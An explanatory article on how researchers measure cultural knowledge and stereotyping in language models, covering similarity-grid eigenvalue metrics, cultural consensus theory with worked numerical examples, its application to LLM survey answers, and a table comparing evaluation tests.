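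The researchers asked a model the same question about every country, recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer, and computed how similar its answers were for each pair of countries. They summarised the resulting grid with two numbers. Effective rank is roughly how many distinct patterns the grid contains, and the spectral gap ratio is higher when the model's answers for different countries are more alike.

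Both numbers depend on the grid's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the similarity each independent pattern accounts for. Effective rank is usually defined as

effective rank = exp(−Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ)

where *q*ᵢ is the *i*-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of them all. Take four countries. If a model gives the same answers for all four, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the effective rank is 1. If it gives completely different answers for each, they are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the rank is 4. If the countries form two matching pairs, they are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the rank is 2. Only in the first case is there a large gap between the two biggest eigenvalues.

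MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) gives an example for each combination.

| | Little agreement across countries | Much agreement across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Few patterns | Religion | House numbers |
| Many patterns | Currency | Food |

All eight models treated food as they treated currency. The researchers concluded that models learn national cuisines as separate, stereotyped labels and miss what countries have in common. Larger models did not reliably score better. Llama's 8-billion-parameter version outscored its 70-billion version, and Gemma's 2- and 9-billion versions scored about the same. No model was larger than 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading chatbots.

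The comparison with people only partly supports the conclusion about food. Eighty people from 16 regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. According to MBZUAI, they too put national dishes near currency at the country-specific end. The models' mistake is clearer for convenience foods, which people expected to be much the same everywhere. The ranking also doesn't show which countries people think have similar cuisines, so it can't confirm that the models missed those similarities.

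A second experiment tested whether the scores predict how well models recommend recipes. GPT-4o simulated users based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to these simulated users in 1,200 conversations. According to an automated judge, Llama models, which had scored well on the patterns, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes than Gemma models, which had done well on older tests of facts. But with so few model families, some other difference between Llama and Gemma could explain this. Seven of the volunteers rated some of the conversations and ranked the models in much the same order as the judge, but they found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

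### Finding the right answers from agreement

Tests of cultural knowledge need an answer key, but outsiders often don't have one. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a way to estimate the key and each person's knowledge at the same time. Their method, cultural consensus theory, assumes that people who know the answers agree with one another, while people who guess agree only by chance.

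Suppose respondent *i* knows the answer to a share *D*ᵢ of the questions, which is their competence, and guesses the rest. If each question has *L* options, two respondents give the same answer with probability

P(match) = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*

The first term covers questions to which both know the answer. On the others at least one of them guesses, and they match one time in *L*. Rearranging gives the agreement corrected for chance:

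[*L* × P(match) − 1] / (*L* − 1) = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ

For example, if Ayşe and Burak give the same answer to 86% of a set of true-or-false questions, their corrected agreement is 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72. Say that the figure is 0.63 for Ayşe and Deniz, and 0.56 for Burak and Deniz. Each figure is the product of two competences, so

Ayşe² = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81

Ayşe's competence is therefore 0.9, Burak's is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 and Deniz's is 0.63/0.9 = 0.7. Nobody had to know a single correct answer.

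The scores then help reconstruct the key. Including lucky guesses, Ayşe is right 95% of the time, Burak 90% and Deniz 85%. If Ayşe answers "true" and the other two "false", and both answers were equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of "true" are (0.95/0.05) × (0.10/0.90) × (0.15/0.85) ≈ 0.37, or a probability of about 27%. "False" therefore goes into the key, even though the most knowledgeable person answered "true".

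*Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* sets out the method's three assumptions: each question has one culturally correct answer, respondents answer independently, and each person's competence is the same across all questions. The study put 234 questions to 135 women and traditional birth attendants. These respondents form 9,045 pairs, so the researchers could check whether a single shared pattern explained the agreement between them. By the usual rule, the first eigenvalue should be more than three times the second.

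### Applying the method to language models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied cultural consensus theory to ten models and to World Values Survey answers from ten countries. They prompted each model in six ways to answer for a country, which gave 60 sets of answers to compare with people's. In the table, a match of 1 means the models' consensus answer was the same as people's on every question. The last column shows how much more of the agreement a single pattern explained among models than among people. Each cell gives the average for five ethnically diverse countries, then for five less diverse ones.

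| Subject | Match with people's consensus | Extra agreement among models |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.12 |
| Religious values | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.17 / 0.18 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.20 / 0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 / 0.36 | −0.03 / −0.31 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the same consensus answers as people but agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, they also agreed more than people did, but often on different answers. On happiness, they agreed less than people did, especially for the less diverse countries.

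The models don't fit the theory's assumptions well. Five of the ten belong to the Qwen family, and each model contributed six sets of answers, so the 60 sets are far from independent. Some of the extra agreement may come from this choice of models. Survey questions about values also don't have correct answers in the way that questions about local plants do, so holding a minority view on divorce doesn't show ignorance.

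Another weakness of the calculation is that Pothugunta and Lalor ignore the sign of each respondent's score, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority can count as highly competent. Ignoring the sign also hides negative scores, which *Physician professionalism*, a study of several generations of doctors, treats as evidence that a group contains subgroups with different views.

### How a stereotyper gets the top score

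Even with these problems fixed, the method would favour stereotypes. *The relevance of traditional knowledge systems for ethnopharmacological research* explains that cultural consensus theory treats the answer most people give as the correct one. Pothugunta and Lalor themselves warn that a high score means closeness to the majority, not better cultural knowledge.

Imagine a long list of yes-or-no questions about how people like to live. On each question, 70% of a country's people give the majority answer, and their answers to different questions are unrelated. Two people chosen at random match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, or 0.16 after correction for chance. Now add a model that always gives the majority answer. It matches each person 70% of the time, or 0.4 after correction. With the formula that gave Ayşe's score,

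model² = (0.4 × 0.4) / 0.16 = 1

The model scores 1.0 for competence and every real member of the culture scores 0.4, even though the model has only repeated the group's most common view, as a stereotyper would. Anyone listening would believe a user from this country who said she held the minority view on some question, but the score doesn't show whether the model would believe her.

Researchers therefore need to measure variation directly. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) counts how many points of a six-point scale a model effectively uses when it rates emotions as a member of a given culture. Scores range from 1, for always giving the same rating, to 6, for using all six ratings equally often. People scored higher than models for every culture and type of emotion, and the gap was widest for Americans, whom the models' training text presumably covers best.

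Practices also vary by region within a country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked people in five regions of India about everyday practices and found that much of this knowledge is regional. Models that were not told the region tended to describe the practices of central and northern India. If a test accepted only those practices as the answer for India, it would mark the models correct even though a person from the south would be marked wrong for accurately describing a different local practice.

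Models sometimes underestimate differences between cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with surveys of 90 societies on 150 everyday situations. The models' estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the measured ones. GPT-5's scores for individualism in China erred towards exaggeration, so a model may exaggerate a famous contrast and underestimate ordinary ones. A test for exaggeration alone would miss the underestimation.

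### Combining the tests

Every test so far is easy to pass without understanding culture. A model that makes no use of cultural information will never stereotype an unusual individual, and one that has memorised the majority's answers will look knowledgeable until the test includes someone who disagrees with the majority. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, since it may cite a nationality that had no effect on its answer.

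Tests need new cases because a model can define a concept correctly and still misuse it, and because it is harder to prepare a model for cases it hasn't seen. A tester could invent an island where a host must refuse a gift twice before accepting it, and ask what a guest should do after a third refusal. No model can have memorised the answer, but the prompt contains everything the model needs, so the test measures reasoning about customs rather than knowledge of real ones. To test that knowledge as well, testers need to ask about real customs in situations that nobody has written about.

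The table compares what each test should find if a model is competent and if it relies on surface cues.

| Test | If the model is competent | If it relies on surface cues | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording: change the language, format or order of options | The answer stays the same | The answer changes | A stored cliché also stays the same, and a new wording can change the question |
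| Conflicting cues: the label suggests one answer and the facts another | It follows facts about the person, and compares claims about a group with what it knows | It follows the label, or whatever the prompt asserts | A model that distrusts every claim resists false customs but also rejects real ones |
| Atypical individuals: the person differs from the group's average | It changes its estimate as far as the evidence justifies | It repeats the usual answer for the group | A model that ignores culture passes unless other questions require it |
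| Variation within groups: compare the spread of answers with people's | It can estimate how many people disagree, and about what | It gives nearly everyone in the group the same view | Random answers also vary, and a model playing one person may reasonably give one view |
| New cases: apply a custom in an unfamiliar situation | It applies the custom correctly, or asks when it lacks information | It uses the nearest familiar culture or a stock phrase | The case may be in the training text, or the prompt may contain the answer |
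| Internal intervention: block information or add a steering vector | Changing what the model represents about the relevant facts changes the answer across wordings and topics | Changing what it represents about the label or wording changes the answer, even when the facts stay the same | One direction can carry several meanings, and outsiders can only test models they can download |
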